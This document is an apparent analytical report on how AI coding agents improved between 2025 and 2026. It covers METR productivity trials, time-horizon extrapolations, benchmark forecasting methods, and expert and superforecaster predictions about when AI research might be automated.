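Both kinds of evidence suggest that agents became much more useful between early 2025 and early 2026. METR's returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup, while time horizons grew much longer. Both also suggest that agents do best when the goal is clear and a program can check the result, as in the Bun port.

Studies differ on how much these abilities have changed ordinary work. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks, yet AI slowed experienced developers down. A year later, the best agent could complete tasks about 12 times as long at the same success rate, while AI had raised output at He and colleagues' company by a factor of 1.5 to 2.09. The first figure measures task length and the second measures output, and an agent that can handle a task 12 times as long doesn't let its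 user finish 12 times as many tasks.

He and colleagues also found that AI users did not gain measurably more than non-users after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, which scored much higher on benchmarks than earlier models. This is weak evidence that the new models made no difference, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the second release and the comparison can't detect improvements that reached everyone at once.

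### Testing the explanations

A shortage of code reviewers is consistent with the doubled workload in He and colleagues' data and the small rise in releases in Demirer and colleagues' study. But the shortage did not set a firm limit on output, because the company kept merging code by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing. If automated review works well, output could rise further without any improvement in agents' ability to write code, but any serious faults it misses will cause problems later.

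Agents often lack knowledge that experienced staff have but haven't written down. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which was not clearly different from zero. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit agents better regardless of context. The developers in METR's first trial also knew their projects well. Bun was a large, established program too, but its code and tests supplied much of the context, and Sumner wrote down more of it before the port began.

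**Selective reporting.** Publicity for successes can explain why projects like the Bun port look so much more impressive than the averages, but not why results vary within He and colleagues' data, which include developers who gained nothing. The companies that allow such studies may still be atypical. He and colleagues regard theirs as close to a best case and treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

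**Choice of tasks.** People tend to give agents the work that suits them. A company that measures time saved only on those tasks will overestimate the saving across all its work. METR's second trial probably underestimated the saving, because developers kept tasks that suited agents out of it. Some developers also told METR that they now chose different tasks because they had agents, so time saved may be a poor guide to the value of what they produced.

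A company could reduce several of these problems by giving teams a new model at randomly chosen times and recording every planned task in advance, including those the teams later abandon. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept using the previous model for a few more weeks. This trial would measure the benefit of the new model over the previous one, but not the benefit of AI as a whole.

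## Forecasts of agent capability and how they turned out

Forecasters have predicted agents' progress by fitting curves to benchmark scores, extending the trend in time horizons, and asking informed people for their guesses. Forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead were often fairly close, while forecasts of time horizons made in early 2026 were mostly too low. Forecasters did worse at predicting the effects of higher scores, such as how much money AI companies would make.

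### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best models. The two most accurate methods first used a model's release date to predict its general ability, then used that ability to predict its benchmark score:

ability = a × date + b

score = σ(c × ability + d)

As in METR's horizon curve, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Ability rises in a straight line, so the score follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that is steepest at 50%. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year, which takes the log-odds from −1.39 to 0. Another year of equal progress takes them to 1.39, or a score of 80%. A third year of equal progress takes the score to 94%, a gain of 14 points, compared with 30 in each of the first two years.

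The researchers tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two models and pick the better one. The other was a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, called the first principal component. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this single number captures about 80% of the variation in scores.

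To test the methods on past data, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models with known scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the best scores in the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table shows the typical error for each method, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Measure of ability | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
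|---|---|---|
| None (straight to the score) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| First principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Forecasting agents is probably harder than these errors suggest. Some test periods lasted only two months, few models were among the best at release, and the six benchmarks used question answering rather than agent tasks.

For their agent forecasts, the researchers used Elo ratings, which were available for nearly all leading models. They made one set of forecasts for their own simple scaffold and another for the best public scaffolds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025:

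| Benchmark | January 2026 forecast, weak set-up | January 2026 forecast, strong set-up | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The forecast for the strong set-up was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The best actual scores can't be used to test the weak set-up forecasts, because they came from better scaffolds as well as newer models. The RE-Bench comparison is uneven for the same reason, and the 1.13 score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than they did. Their 95% interval was very wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

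Each miss has a plausible explanation. The SWE-bench curve assumed that agents could eventually reach 100%, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks. On Cybench, developers had put much less effort into elicitation, so the early scores probably understated what models could do. Nearly all the models in the data were also released before companies began training models to reason at length. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change could make their forecasts too low.

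### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both measures of ability have drawbacks for long-term forecasts. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models rated at the time, and a principal component stops rising once models saturate the benchmarks behind it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids much of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one scale that can be extended.

The index works much like the second of the two formulas above, applied to dozens of benchmarks at once. Each model has one ability score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they were not run on the same benchmarks, provided that results from enough other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark when an old one saturates.

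Cotra used the index for a forecast in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The index then covered 37 benchmarks, and its top score, 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted a top score of 169 by the end of 2026, almost exactly what the trend implied. The index's fitted curves can convert an overall score into scores on particular benchmarks, and 169 corresponds to about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. Cotra expected the actual score to be nearer 80%, because progress tends to slow as a benchmark approaches saturation.

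A prediction that the top score would end the year at 169 now looks low. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 when it included other developers' models. At that pace, the top score would reach about 176 by the end of the year.

The index is good for detecting such changes in speed, but its units are abstract. An employer or a government can't tell from a forecast of 176 what agents will be able to do. What agents with that score can do depends partly on how heavily the index relies on math and programming.

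### Extending the time horizon

Time horizons are easier to interpret, and the arithmetic is simple. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from H1 to H2 is

D × log2(H2/H1)

A working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, which is about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 24 months if each takes seven.

In its 2025 study, METR projected that agents would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That range now looks too late. METR's measurements passed 16 hours in May 2026, so even a return to the seven-month doubling would bring a one-month horizon by about May 2028. If the best agents have since reached a 40-hour working week, as reports in November suggested, they would reach one month around July 2027 at the faster recent rate, or February 2028 at the seven-month rate.

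An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 40, each date would come one doubling later, which is 3.6 months at the fast rate and seven at the slow one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a larger effect. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for GPT-5, agents would need another 2.3 doublings, which would add eight months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

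Choosing the doubling time is harder, because estimates for the same period keep changing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for the first part of 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had exceeded expectations. Anyone who revised a long-range forecast after each release would have moved the predicted date back after GPT-5, then forward a few months later.

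The trend also may not stay exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in three years. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold in the same period. A few noisy data points can't reliably distinguish a constant doubling time from one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

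Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not show what work an agent with a given horizon could take over. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had long used time horizons to predict when AI would be able to take over coding at AI companies. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon AI would need to do this, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how long that gain takes to double. Speedup is closer to the outcome they care about, but METR's developer trials showed that it is easy to misestimate.

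### The AI Digest survey

People can consider factors that a fitted curve omits. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the year ahead. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual result |
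|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were off in the same direction as those of Pimpale and colleagues, and by similar amounts. Their RE-Bench forecasts were much more accurate. According to Epoch AI, many of those who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

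OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and that one model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward.

Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the actual result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench, which is reasonably good for amateurs. But five benchmarks in one year are a small test, and their scores tend to rise together.

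Accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of who is right about the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well. Similarly, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### Predictions for 2026

Cotra had a good forecasting record, having come third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a longer horizon because growth might have sped up.

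Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra withdrew the January forecast and guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. The horizons of about a working week (40 hours) reported in November suggest that the January median was much too low. The later guess may prove too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months at the fast rate, but the newest models may already be well past 40 hours.

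METR's own staff did not clearly foresee this growth either. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, a prediction market page, quotes an informal poll of about a dozen of them. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. An outcome with a 29% chance is not very surprising, but most of the forecasts were too low.

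Cotra's forecasts of particular abilities also included a clear miss. She listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, including writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was writing about "the avalanche that hit math".

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a larger and more varied group every month, including AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked them about METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these medians:

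| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That result had already reached the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the experts' forecast.

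Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. The experts' median therefore matched the long-run trend, although METR had reported in January that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days. Their forecast for eight hours was even more cautious. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the May result, it would reach eight hours by about the end of February 2027, so a median of 2030 implies that progress will slow sharply. If the 80% horizon is still between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, agents with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would already have an 80% horizon of between seven and ten hours.

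The same panel gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median date if they do was 2050. The experts' underestimates of METR's time horizon are a reason to give less weight to their predictions about the speed of software progress. They don't show that the 2050 date is wrong, because an expert could expect rapid progress on software tasks and slow progress in medicine, law or management.

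### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario described. A preliminary analysis in July raised the estimate to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

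The largest revision came on November 10, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By its definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

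Their reasoning starts from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, which works out to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November. The group then estimated a date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

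| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
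| Run the group's existing model, keeping only the scenarios with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or staff reports. If AI's share is kept at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup would put AI's own contribution at about 1.2 to 2.1. At the low end, the observation would contradict the group's August forecasts less strongly.

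The earliest date also comes from a model that had given the true outcome less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the scenarios that matched November's figure, which is sensible if the model is sound. If its structure is wrong, the few remaining scenarios may match for the wrong reasons. They looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the scenarios to show a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

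### Why Ege Erdil expects a later date

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In a November debate with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traced most of the disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems find ways to use a fixed supply of computing power more efficiently. The improved systems then find further efficiencies, and the cycle continues until years of progress have happened in months.

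Whether such an explosion occurs depends on two opposing effects. Better AI researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that the first effect would outweigh the second for long enough, and gives a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated during 2027.

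Existing evidence supports parts of both positions. METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably at one company. But agents did poorly in Epoch AI's test of original research, and AI research also requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly improvements would become harder to find once AI did all the work, and neither result shows this.

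Their headline dates are also for different events, so a person could consistently believe both. Kokotajlo's 2027 refers to AI research, while Erdil's 2040 refers to all work, including physical work that would require many robots.

The coming year will provide some evidence, but probably not enough to settle the matter. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2027 and another gives 10%. If it doesn't happen, the second forecaster will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the first 45%, so the evidence would favor the second by only two to one. If it does happen, the evidence would favor the first by more than five to one. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are more modest, and include AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

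### From scores to effects in the world

Erdil's late date is compatible with fast progress on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a central difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is that Lifland regards benchmark gains as better evidence of progress toward replacing human workers than Erdil does. METR also found significant disagreement about what measurements of AI research ability imply when it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters.

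The AI Digest survey allows a direct comparison because the same people forecast both benchmark scores and real-world effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, based on December's sales. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained it. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

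The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

So even if the respondents had known the scores in advance, they could not have worked out from them how large the effects would be, or even whether to raise or lower their forecasts. Revenue can grow quickly without agents that work alone for days, because customers also pay for help with short tasks. An agent can also beat the experts' average on RE-Bench without being able to run a research program. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely involve several pieces of work at once, while real AI research can involve millions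 of lines of code.

Companies' internal data suggest that forecasts based on time horizons may overstate what agents do at work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the companies measure human time, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with a scenario in which agents soon do months of research alone.

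In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no achievement in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because employers would still have to reorganize jobs and people would have to adapt. This seems right for most occupations but is less reassuring about AI research, where the company that develops a new model is also the employer and can use it before anyone else.

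### Will progress speed up or slow down?

The main argument for acceleration is that AI now contributes to its own improvement. Patel, who earlier in 2026 thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI's fast progress in fields where answers can be checked influenced Patel, as did the thought that much of AI research may be such a field. But results on METR's judgment tasks and Epoch AI's research test suggest agents are still much weaker at the parts of research that can't be checked quickly.

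The argument for a slowdown is that some causes of recent progress can't continue at the same rate. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, before accounting for AI's own contribution. Some observers expected a slowdown to begin in 2026, but METR's time horizons show no sign of one so far.

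For the next year or so, the choice between these views moves the forecast date by only months. Agents with a 40-hour horizon would reach a horizon of one working month by early 2028 even if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately. Over three years, a 3.6-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by about 1,000, while a seven-month one would multiply it by about 35. Neither figure includes any further acceleration from AI doing the research.
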